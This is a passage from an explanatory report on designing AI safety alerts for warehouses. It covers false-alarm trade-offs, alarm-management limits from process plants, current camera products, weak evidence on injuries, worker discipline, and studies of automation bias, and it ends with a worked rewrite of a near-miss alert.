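Suppose the camera software in the invented warehouse has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of only 1%. Each day it detects 18 of the 20 real near misses, but it also raises about 200 false alerts from the 19,980 harmless encounters. Of the roughly 218 alerts, 18, or about 8%, are real.

If each alert takes three minutes to check, the day's alerts take 654 minutes, or 218 minutes for each of the three supervisors, which is 45% of an eight-hour shift. The company could instead set a stricter threshold, so that the software needs stronger evidence before it sends an alert.

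| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real near misses detected per day | 18 | 15 |
| Real near misses missed per day | 2 | 5 |
| False alerts per day | About 200 | About 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 43% |
| Checking time per shift | 218 minutes (45%) | 35 minutes (7%) |

A supplier's accuracy figure does not show which is better. *Manual Vs AI Near Miss Detection* (2026), an article by the camera-software seller Voxel, advertises over 95% detection accuracy after tuning to the site. If accuracy means the share of encounters classified correctly, software that never sent an alert would be 99.9% accurate in the invented warehouse, because 19,980 of the 20,000 encounters are harmless. A buyer therefore needs to know the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately.

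Real systems have the same trade-off. In one parking test of the Bluetooth sensors, a detection rate of 97.3% came with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but raising the detection rate to 99.2% increased the false-alarm rate to 19%.

The invented rates may also make today's general-purpose AI look better than it is. *LogiScope-VQA* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models that analyse images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions about images and videos, mostly from real logistics sites. The best model answered 71% correctly, ten students with no logistics training averaged 73%, and a warehouse safety specialist scored 95%. The students beat every model at picking out small details in wide, cluttered, low-resolution footage, which is typical of warehouse cameras. On questions about whether people were operating equipment properly, the best commercial model scored 81%, but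 always giving the most common answer would have scored 80%.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the models 100 scenes with a real hazard and a matching set without one from the same cameras. Most models detected over 60% of the hazards, but their false-alarm rates varied widely, and most models leaned towards reporting risks that were not there. A test with equal numbers of dangerous and safe scenes makes this look milder than it would be on a real floor. If a model with 60% sensitivity had a false-alarm rate of 10%, the invented warehouse would get 12 true and about 2,000 false alerts a day, which would take 100 hours to check. (The models were not products tuned to a particular site, which may well do better, and image-editing software had altered about a fifth of the dataset to include more rare risks.)

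### Alarm limits from process plants

Chemical plants and refineries had this problem decades ago, when computerised control made adding an alarm almost free. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there in 1994. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing from an oil and gas industry group, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Its operators routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

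Three documents now guide alarm management in such plants: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre has compiled their suggested limits.

| Measure, for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
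| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The guidance also suggests that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and only 5% high. If half the alarms are high priority, either the plant is extremely unsafe or the priorities are set badly.

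The target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess the problem, act, and see the reading recover. In daily terms, Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* gives about 150 alarms as probably acceptable and about 300 as the most that one operator position can manage. Emerson, which makes control systems, reports that all three documents give the same maximum of 12 an hour, and that the targets come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees. The targets are therefore informed rules of thumb rather than measured limits of human attention.

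With the looser threshold, each supervisor in the invented warehouse gets about 73 alerts a shift, or 1.5 every ten minutes. This is above the target but below the maximum, so a supplier could call the load manageable. But if each alert took the full ten minutes that the target allows, 73 alerts would take over 12 hours, longer than the eight-hour shift. Alerts under the stricter threshold would take about two hours. The actual time per alert depends on whether the supervisor watches a clip or walks to the aisle.

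The limits also come from a different kind of job. A control room operator sits in front of the alarm screen, while a shift supervisor walks the floor, talks to drivers and gets messages from the maintenance agent. IChemE Safety Centre says that its limits apply to process industries with central control rooms and that others should calibrate their own. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) covers continuous, batch and discrete processes but is also written for process plants. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of its guide, has sections on remote sites and the role of field staff in handling alarms, which may suit a supervisor with a phone better. Both are newer than the IChemE guidance, so a company adopting a limit should check the current text. A warehouse could reasonably start well below one alert every ten minutes and adjust the limit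 after timing real responses.

An average alarm rate can hide short periods when operators receive more alarms than they can handle. Hollifield describes a plant that averaged 138 alarms a day over one week, well within the limit. But 118 of the week's alarms came in one 40-minute flood and 134 in another lasting 30 minutes. He estimates that operators probably missed 182 of them, counting only those above ten in each ten-minute period. A warehouse could see the same pattern when several lorries arrive together, which is also when forklifts and people on foot are most likely to get in each other's way.

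### Reducing false alerts without missing more hazards

A site should fix the sources of most false alerts before raising the threshold. Hollifield reports that only 10 to 30 individual alarms commonly account for 60 to 80% of all alarm events, often because they are badly configured. Suppose 120 of the 200 daily false alerts in the invented warehouse come from three cameras that misclassify reflections on plastic wrapping as people. Moving those cameras would leave 80 false alerts and still catch 18 near misses. Checking time would fall from 218 to 98 minutes a shift.

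Switching off alerts from the three cameras would save more time, but it would hide any real near misses there. ISA-18.2 allows operators to "shelve", or temporarily suppress, an alarm, and the IChemE Safety Centre describes time limits after which the alarm returns. A supervisor might shelve a camera's alerts for an hour during building work. Without a time limit, she could forget to turn them back on and leave the aisle unmonitored for months.

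One cause can also set off many alarms. Slaugenhaupt gives the example of an air compressor that fails, so every device that depends on it raises its own alarm. Once the operators know about the compressor, the system should suppress the other alarms. Similarly, if a late delivery blocks five cameras, the supervisor needs one message about the delivery that lists the five affected aisles.

The larger reduction in alerts may come from deciding whether a finding needs one at all. Under HSE's principles, every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time for it. If a driver and a worker have a near miss because both were looking the other way, and both then leave, the supervisor has nothing to do in the next few minutes, so the finding belongs in the safety manager's log. EEMUA's guide similarly separates alarms from alerts, events and prompts. In a warehouse, software may be unable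 to detect whether the cause of a near miss has gone. The company could alert the supervisor to a near miss only if the cameras still detect an obstruction or the same place has had another near miss recently, and accept that this rule will sometimes be wrong.

Slaugenhaupt objects to setting a target number of alarms, since the right number depends on how urgent and complicated the responses are and how experienced the operator is. This is a fair reason not to delete useful alarms to meet a target. But even useful alerts take time to handle, and the supervisor's shift has only 480 minutes, so somebody still has to add up how long they take.

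### Who should choose the threshold

After these repairs, the company still has to choose between missing more near misses and sending more false alerts. With the original figures, the looser threshold detects three more near misses a day but produces 183 more alerts. That is 61 more alerts and about three hours of supervisors' time for each extra near miss detected.

The three hours could be worth spending if they prevented an injury, but the comparison assumes that supervisors check all 218 alerts with equal care. If a heavy load leads them to skip more than one alert in six at random, they will see fewer than 15 of the 18 real ones, and the stricter threshold will catch more. (How people weigh an alert they do look at is a question for the next section.)

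Everyone involved has a stake in the choice of threshold. A supplier may prefer many alerts, to avoid blame for missed hazards, or few, to avoid customer complaints. The supervisor knows how much work the alerts cause but has a reason to want fewer. The workers on foot bear most of the risk of a missed hazard and spend no time checking alerts. The safety manager has the broadest view, so she should decide after hearing from the supervisors and the worker representatives. She should record the expected result in plain numbers, such as "We expect five near misses a day to go undetected." If she finds neither threshold acceptable, the decision should go to somebody who can pay for more staff, better cameras or a physical barrier.

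She can use different thresholds for different purposes. Supervisors could receive the 35 alerts that pass the stricter threshold, while the other 183, of which about three are real, go into a log. Watching all 183 for ten seconds each would take half an hour a day and be very dull. Counting them by location might be more useful, since a corner that produces 20 weak alerts a week is worth a visit if similar corners produce two. The automatic slow-down can have its own, looser threshold, because no supervisor has to check each needless slow-down.

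### What current products send, and to whom

Most products of this kind rely on cameras. *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety*, a critical review of the research, found that every commercial application it examined used image sensors.

*Event Recognition for Improved Safety Management*, a case study for the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a typical system. An Irish company's software connects to a site's existing security cameras and applies rules that the customer sets, for instance about speeding, high-visibility clothing or people in restricted areas. It logs each event so that safety managers can analyse it and write reports. A British retailer used the results to review its induction and training, and an Irish shipping company used them to plan safety campaigns about cranes. Both responses fit the "days or weeks" row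 of the routing table.

Voxel's product also covers the "minutes" row. It sends supervisors alerts ranked by priority, and they can review incidents and assign tasks on a phone. Each task has an owner and a deadline. Intenseye's *What a Safety AI Agent Actually Does in Your EHS Program* (2026) describes an AI agent, Chief, that turns an alert into a plan for a coaching conversation with the worker involved. The safety manager reviews the plan first. Chief also summarises the data for different readers, such as frontline supervisors and site leaders.

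A "command layer" connects many systems, not only cameras. NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence* presents an open-source design in which specialised agents share data from the warehouse's management software, sensors and documents. An equipment agent tracks forklifts and their maintenance. A safety agent handles incidents, checklists and alerts. An operations agent manages tasks and staffing. NVIDIA says the operations agent also "executes fixes", so it may take some actions itself rather than only advise.

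In the invented warehouse, such a layer could detect that a truck involved in two near misses also has an overdue brake inspection, and send the finding to maintenance instead of attributing the near misses to the aisle. But one failure could cut off every route, so the driver's buzzer and the emergency stop should never depend on the command layer. The supervisor also needs a visible sign that the connection is working, because otherwise a broken connection looks the same as a night with no alerts.

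In NVIDIA's design, after software extracts data from a document such as an invoice, the system accepts the result, sends it for a quick or expert review, or rejects it for reprocessing. A company might want to sort safety findings in the same way. But automatically accepting that an encounter was harmless is riskier than accepting an invoice, because somebody will probably notice a wrong invoice when they try to pay it, while nobody may look again at a near miss that the software has dismissed.

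Buyers should ask any supplier what happens when a deadline passes overnight. Voxel describes task owners, deadlines and completion tracking, but a hazard can remain when its task is overdue or has been marked complete. EU-OSHA warns that safety officers may concentrate on the risks the cameras show them and neglect others. A camera that counts speeding trucks won't detect rusted racking, so the safety manager still needs time to inspect the warehouse in person.

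### Evidence on injuries

A short search of the web and of medical and computer science databases found no independent field study of whether AI camera systems reduce injuries in warehouses, though one may exist.

The most closely related studies are small. *Forklift Safety*, a US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health pilot study by Bobick, Hause and colleagues, tested blue and red warning lights on three forklifts in a warehouse for four months and asked nine employees about them. The lights did not use AI, and nine people's answers cannot show an effect on injuries. The US National Safety Council studied a computer vision system for risks from working at height, using five months of safety observations from one company and monthly interviews with one of its safety leaders. The EU-OSHA case study collected views on benefits and problems but did not measure injuries.

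*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* tested a related idea more directly by comparing hospital patients under AI video monitoring with similar patients without it. The monitored group had 17 falls, six of which caused injuries above the study's threshold, and the other group had 20 falls, with four such injuries. Falls were slightly less frequent with monitoring (1.02 against 1.29 per 1,000 patient-days), but monitoring was not significantly associated with injuries. The odds ratio for injury among patients who fell was 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 12.9, so the result is compatible with anything from a large benefit to serious harm, and measuring an effect on such rare injuries would take much more data.

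Suppliers report large reductions in injuries at their customers' sites. Voxel lists several, but without comparison sites that lacked the system. A single warehouse can also misread its own figures. If a site normally has four forklift injuries a year, it will have two or fewer in about one year out of four by chance alone. A company that buys cameras after an unusually bad year will probably see an improvement even if the cameras don't work. Near-miss counts are larger but less trustworthy as evidence, since they also fall when somebody raises the threshold or blocks a camera with a pallet.

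The cameras can still be useful. If they show that four near misses happened at the same corner and the company clears it, the company has removed a hazard. But the benefit comes from clearing the corner, so a company that buys the cameras without giving anybody time to act on the findings should expect little from them.

### Coaching, discipline and reporting

One reason not to blame the driver shown in footage of a near miss is that many alerts are false. With the looser threshold, only one alert in 12 is real, so a company that disciplined drivers based on alerts alone would be wrong 11 times out of 12. Counting alerts per driver is little better, because some drivers encounter more pedestrians. Suppose one driver has 2,000 encounters with pedestrians in a month because she works near the loading bay, while another has 500 in a quiet aisle. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, she will get about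 20 false alerts and he will get about five, even if both drive perfectly.

Even when a near miss is real, the driver may not be at fault. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) warns that people often blame operator error for failures caused by poor alarm design. In aisle 14, pallets blocked the driver's view, and coaching every driver who used the aisle would not have moved them.

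Discipline could also stop workers from reporting what the cameras miss. Voxel lists fear of blame among the reasons why workers don't report near misses, along with pressure from colleagues, lack of time and the belief that nothing will change. It argues that cameras avoid much of this problem because they record events whether or not anyone reports them. That is true of events in front of a camera, but a camera can't detect that a brake pedal has gone soft. The company running the warehouse also needs independent reports of near misses to find out how many the software fails to detect. If drivers stop reporting, the five missed near misses a day disappear from the records, and the software seems to miss fewer than it does.

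The same short search found no independent study that measured how disciplinary use of camera footage affects reporting. But EU-OSHA reports that workers may fear surveillance, especially where they and their employer distrust each other. It recommends involving workers and their representatives, explaining how the employer will use the data, and offering features such as body blurring.

Blurring video clips protects workers' anonymity less than it seems to, because anybody with the rota can work out who was driving forklift 12 at 10:14. Individual coaching also requires knowing whom to coach, so a company that plans it cannot keep a promise of anonymity. The company would do better to state who may view unblurred clips, for what purpose and for how long, and to let worker representatives inspect a log of every viewing.

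Coaching can be useful if a person has watched the clip and looked for causes beyond the driver. The driver should also see the footage and be able to explain what it leaves out, such as a horn that no camera recorded. Under Intenseye's arrangement, the safety manager reviews the coaching plan before the conversation, so she at least has the chance to drop it. But if the same AI wrote both the alert and the plan, a mistake in the alert will carry over into the plan, and the plan may make a false alert look more convincing.

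A complete ban on discipline would be hard to defend, because the company has to act if footage shows a driver deliberately steering at a colleague as a joke. Before the cameras start recording, the company and the worker representatives can agree on a narrow list of such cases and on having a person investigate each one. An ordinary slip, such as failing to look over a shoulder once, should stay off the list. Drivers should know that reporting their own slips will not lead to punishment, and those who report should hear what the company changed as a result.

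## Helping people judge AI advice

A person who reads an alert can still make two opposite mistakes. She may accept wrong advice, such as a proposal to return a truck with worn brakes to service, or reject correct advice, such as a warning about a corner where somebody is about to get hurt. Automation bias leads to the first mistake. A run of false alarms can lead to the second, and false alarms would be common at the looser threshold in the invented warehouse, where 11 out of 12 alerts are false. Reducing one mistake can also make the other more likely, since supervisors whom the company teaches to distrust the software may ignore it when it is right.

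### Why an agreement rate hides both mistakes

Suppose the maintenance agent sends a supervisor 100 proposals, and the workshop later finds that 90 were right and 10 were wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (90) | 82 | 8 |
| Wrong advice (10) | 8 | 2 |

The supervisor approved 90% of the proposals, the same share as someone who judged every one correctly, but she approved eight of the ten wrong ones and blocked eight good ones.

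The consulting firm BCG recommends comparing how often reviewers reject an AI's output with how often tests found it to be wrong. If tests found errors in 20% of the output and reviewers reject only 5%, the reviewers are probably missing some errors. The comparison is easy and worth making, but it would not reveal this supervisor's mistakes, because her rejection rate and the agent's error rate are both 10%. The company needs separate figures for right and wrong proposals. She accepted 91% of the right ones (82 of 90) and rejected 20% of the wrong ones (2 of 10).

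Even these figures include cases where the advice made no difference because the supervisor had already reached the same answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, dealt with this by recording people's answers before showing them the advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer from CORA and could change their own. CORA is an AI system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook.

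Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). So they rejected about a third of the advice that would have helped them and gave in to about a third of the advice that harmed them, in a study where the average result was a clear improvement. (Some of that improvement may have come from simply thinking again, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.)

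### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

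In a smaller experiment on false alarms in brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated scans as unremarkable when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm and when they worked without the AI.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly after right advice | Mammograms graded correctly after wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable with a false AI finding |
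|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Wrong advice misled the least experienced readers most in both experiments. Very experienced readers seemed unaffected by the false aneurysms, but with only 30 readings in each group this could easily be luck. Even very experienced mammogram readers got fewer than half the images right after wrong advice.

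The mammography figures are too alarming to use as estimates for ordinary work. The review *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the AI was simulated, with a particular error rate of 12 wrong suggestions in 40, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they perform with a real product. The experiment also compared right advice with wrong advice, and some of the 12 images given wrong advice may have been hard to grade even without advice.

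The ten correct suggestions at the start were meant to make the system credible. A supplier's demonstration on ten well-chosen clips could have the same effect on warehouse supervisors, even if nobody intends it. The training should therefore include clips that the software got wrong, preferably from the same site.

General training in AI is a doubtful substitute. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When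 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The scores are averaged over all six cases, so the harm in the three flawed ones was probably greater. But every doctor had access to AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because the second group missed out on good advice, rather than because bad advice misled them. The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show that the course was useless, only that doctors who had taken it still did worse when the advice was wrong.

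Time pressure had a less obvious effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved to the AI's side of an important 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right judgement with a wrong one in 38. Changes from right to wrong made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but experts seemed to make larger errors when hurried. The analysis was only descriptive because too few usable results remained for the planned tests.

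That 7% has a different denominator from the 35% of cases in which Chanda's physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so the lower figure is less reassuring than it looks. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the 35% is a share of the cases where bad advice could do harm. A supplier that reports "supervisors were misled in only 7% of cases" should have to say which cases it counted.

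Advice can also change how sure people are without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for changes they made after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a grade, they said about equally often that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI. A safety manager might likewise think a clip looks harmless, see that the software agrees, and close the report without looking again.

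### Amazon's managers and the staffing software

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often people reject good advice. At work, there is often no known answer to compare the advice with, so it can be hard to tell whether rejecting it was a mistake or a useful correction.

In July 2026 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents and messages about software that recommends where warehouse staff should work. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) summarises the report. One program, DOPLERS, calculates staffing plans, and another, Full Facility Load Balancing, recommends moving people between areas as the volume of parcels changes. Managers repeatedly overrode the recommendations, worked around them or asked engineers to turn the controls off. *Amazon*, from the Greek site newmoney, describes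 a manager who asked for the controls to be turned off soon after a pilot started. Within minutes a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement.

The managers had practical reasons. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports complaints that the software removed staff after a brief dip in parcels, although the work might return minutes later. Other complaints were that it took people away from critical areas and left some idle while different systems synchronised. One manager doubted that it could distinguish a large, strong man from a 67-year-old woman weighing less than 45 kg when somebody had to chase parcels. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers feared losing productivity if their areas had too few people.

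That fear might reflect good knowledge of the warehouse floor, or a wish to keep spare staff. Amazon's own documents suggest that some sites did want to keep spare staff. According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the documents describe warehouses that assigned more people than necessary, altered time records to hide hours and exploited loopholes in the rules.

Amazon told Business Insider that the report's central premise was wrong. According to IT之家, Amazon said that it was testing the technology at a small number of US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. It also said that some of the material came from an early planning document and did not describe how the system now worked.

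Amazon's internal plans included using the software at dozens of North American sites, with possible savings of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a figure the company calls theoretical. Amazon also planned to track manual changes more closely and restrict them, and Shopifreaks reports that "hard enforcement" was the goal for 2026. If managers could no longer refuse a recommendation, the software would become agentic.

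None of these accounts compares the results of shifts that followed the software's advice with those of shifts that did not, so they don't show who was right. They also concern staffing and productivity rather than injuries.

According to one of Amazon's documents, nobody can properly measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly true. If a manager keeps ten people in packing against the software's advice, nobody finds out what would have happened if she had moved them. But the company could learn this without enforcing every decision. It could ask managers to follow the advice on randomly chosen shifts, unless it looks dangerous, and compare the results with those from other shifts.

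Engineers could also use the refusals to improve the software. Suppose people give a brief dip in volume as their reason for half of the refusals. The engineers could then try making the software wait 15 minutes before it recommends a move. They would not learn this under a rule that prevents refusals.

Dismissed safety alerts raise the same doubt. If the night supervisor in the invented warehouse dismisses 30 alerts in a row from the camera at the canteen door, she may have stopped paying attention, or the camera may be misidentifying plastic wrapping as people. The company should check the clips before it blames her.

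### Ways of presenting the advice

#### Asking for the person's judgement first

One way to try to stop people from copying the AI is to make them answer before they see its advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US doctors, who diagnosed written cases with the help of a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and others gave their own first. Both groups then received a summary in which the AI compared its analysis with the doctor's and criticised each diagnosis.

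Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% with conventional resources alone. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% CI 1.1 to 16).

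This is mildly discouraging for anyone who expects better decisions from asking people first. But the researchers did not plant wrong advice, and the main argument for answering first is that it might protect people when the advice is wrong. The AI was also good at the task by itself, with an average score of 87%, so doctors may have gained from following it closely. (As in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the combination did not beat the better partner alone.)

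The AI in the trial also seems to have relied on the doctor's diagnoses when it received them first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. An AI that is supposed to provide a second opinion should therefore produce it before it receives the first one.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice leaves a useful record, even if it does not improve decisions. When doctors answered first, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. A company cannot count such changes if it records only the final decision. In the invented warehouse, the mechanic could write down the thickness of the brake pads and whether he would postpone the inspection before the agent's proposal appears. This takes a little longer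 but may help him keep his skills, which a later section covers.

#### Showing the source evidence

People need evidence to check advice, and the FDA's fourth criterion for medical software is based on this idea. But evidence can also persuade people who have not really checked anything.

In the dermatology study, the physicians judged whether each passage that CORA cited supported its answer. Their judgements were, on the whole, a useful sign of whether CORA was right. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians found at least one supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But the citations had opposite effects depending on whether CORA was right.

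| What the physician had to do | With a citation judged supportive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt CORA's right answer after starting with a wrong one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Keep a right answer against CORA's wrong one | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians accepted most of both the right and the wrong advice. Without such a citation, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice but also two-thirds of the right advice. Chanda and colleagues think the problem is passages that discuss the right disease or drug but do not establish the answer. They acknowledge that the numbers are small and that they did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have differed in other ways.

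For a warehouse, the lesson is to show evidence that could prove the advice wrong. Suppose the maintenance agent proposes postponing forklift 7's inspection and cites the manufacturer's page on brake wear. That page has no information about forklift 7 itself. If the agent also showed the last measured pad thickness, its date and the legal or manufacturer's limit, the mechanic could check the proposal and disagree if necessary. BCG suggests giving reviewers a short summary of the evidence for and against an output. This is a consultancy's opinion, without an experiment behind it, but it addresses the right problem, because supporting evidence alone gives reviewers no reason to reject the advice.

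#### Stating uncertainty

Software could also help people decide which advice to check carefully. After the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed showing users the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. He also suggested teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of stating uncertainty on 72 doctors with AI training. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate, serious errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a red, amber or green traffic light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage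 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is promising but far from settled. The trial is a preprint, and its wide confidence interval includes quite a small benefit. The doctors received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. The average score also cannot show whether the cues stopped doctors from accepting errors or encouraged them to accept good advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from confidence scores on average.

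Some of the success may be because the score was an average from three AI models from different families, so ChatGPT was not simply rating its own work. A warehouse could use a second sensor in the same way. If the ceiling cameras detect a truck passing within half a metre of somebody, but the truck's own scanner detects nothing within two metres, the alert could show amber. This only works if the two sensors don't share a blind spot.

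A number on an alert also has to mean what the supervisor thinks it means. Suppose the software displays "97% confidence" on every alert that passes the stricter threshold, but only 43% of those alerts are real. She will trust the first few far too much and may later ignore the figure. A more useful message would be "About four in ten alerts like this are real."

#### Explanations

The experiments give little support for the idea that explanations help people find an AI's mistakes. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI without improving their joint decisions. In one study, heat maps marking the parts of a scan behind an AI's diagnosis made radiologists quicker to defer to it, whether it was right or wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations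 made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A likely reason is that an explanation can make advice easier to believe without making it easier to check. "The brakes are safe because their wear pattern is normal" sounds reasonable, but a mechanic cannot test it without knowing which wear patterns the agent classifies as normal. If the explanation is instead "I assumed 40 hours of use since the last measurement", he can compare that figure with the truck's hour meter and reject the proposal if the meter shows 140 hours.

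Before adding an explanation, a designer should ask what the reader could do with it if the advice were wrong. If the reader could do nothing with it, the explanation will probably only make them more likely to accept the advice.

#### Deliberate friction

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of slowing people down in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment with 199 participants. People had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it to appear, or click to request it. They accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with simple explanations. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

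Later results make it doubtful that friction is enough for professionals. Everett's trial found no overall advantage in making doctors answer first. Chanda's physicians had to answer first and then rate every citation before they could change their answer, yet they abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a citation supported the wrong one. The study had no group that skipped these steps, so the steps may have made such mistakes less common, but they did not prevent them.

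The type of friction probably matters. An "Are you sure?" box gives the mechanic no new information, and after a week he will click it without reading. A field that requires today's pad thickness makes him measure the brake. The company should keep such steps for the few decisions that could hurt somebody, because adding them to all 400 of the agent's actions would cause approval fatigue, which the next section covers. A driver with one second to brake should not face any added step.

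### One near-miss alert, written twice

A forklift reverses past a worker in aisle 14 of the invented warehouse, and the shift supervisor receives this alert:

> HIGH RISK near miss in aisle 14. AI confidence: 97%. Cause: the driver of forklift 12 failed to look behind. Recommended action: coach the driver. Accept or dismiss?

A better version would read:

> Forklift 12 may have had a near miss at the north end of aisle 14 at 10:14, when it reversed past a person on foot at an estimated distance of half a metre. Watch the ten-second clip and choose "near miss", "harmless" or "cannot tell". The evidence for a near miss is that both cameras show the truck still moving as it passed, and this corner has had three other near misses this month. However, the person may have seen the truck coming, and the cameras cannot show what the driver could see from the cab. About four in ten alerts from these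 cameras are real. By 10:45, go to the corner and check whether anything blocks the driver's view. If so, have it moved or lower the speed limit. If nobody has responded by 10:45, the limit will drop automatically.

The studies of doctors support some of these changes better than others.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Possible near miss" replaces "HIGH RISK" | The software has estimated a distance, and most of its alerts are false |
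| "Four in ten" replaces "97%" | The supervisor can compare the figure with her own experience of the alerts |
| She records her view of the clip | The company can later count how often she was right, though answering first may not make her more accurate |
| The alert lists evidence on both sides | Supporting evidence alone can persuade people to accept a wrong answer |
| The alert no longer states a cause | The cameras cannot tell whether the driver failed to look or pallets blocked the view, and a confident explanation might stop her from finding out |
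| She visits the corner | She can learn something there that does not depend on the cameras |
| Three equally easy answers replace "accept or dismiss" | She can express doubt, and agreeing takes no less effort than disagreeing |
| The speed limit drops if she does not respond | The corner is safer if she is busy or has stopped trusting the alerts |

She might dismiss the alert if she saw only the figure of four in ten, so she also needs to see the three earlier near misses. They make this alert more likely to be real than the average one, and give her a reason to visit the corner even if this encounter turns out to be harmless.

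The better alert takes longer to deal with, so the company should ask for a visit only when something suggests that the hazard is still there, as the three earlier near misses do here. It should let the supervisor handle other alerts by watching the clip.

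## Supervising AI that acts on its own

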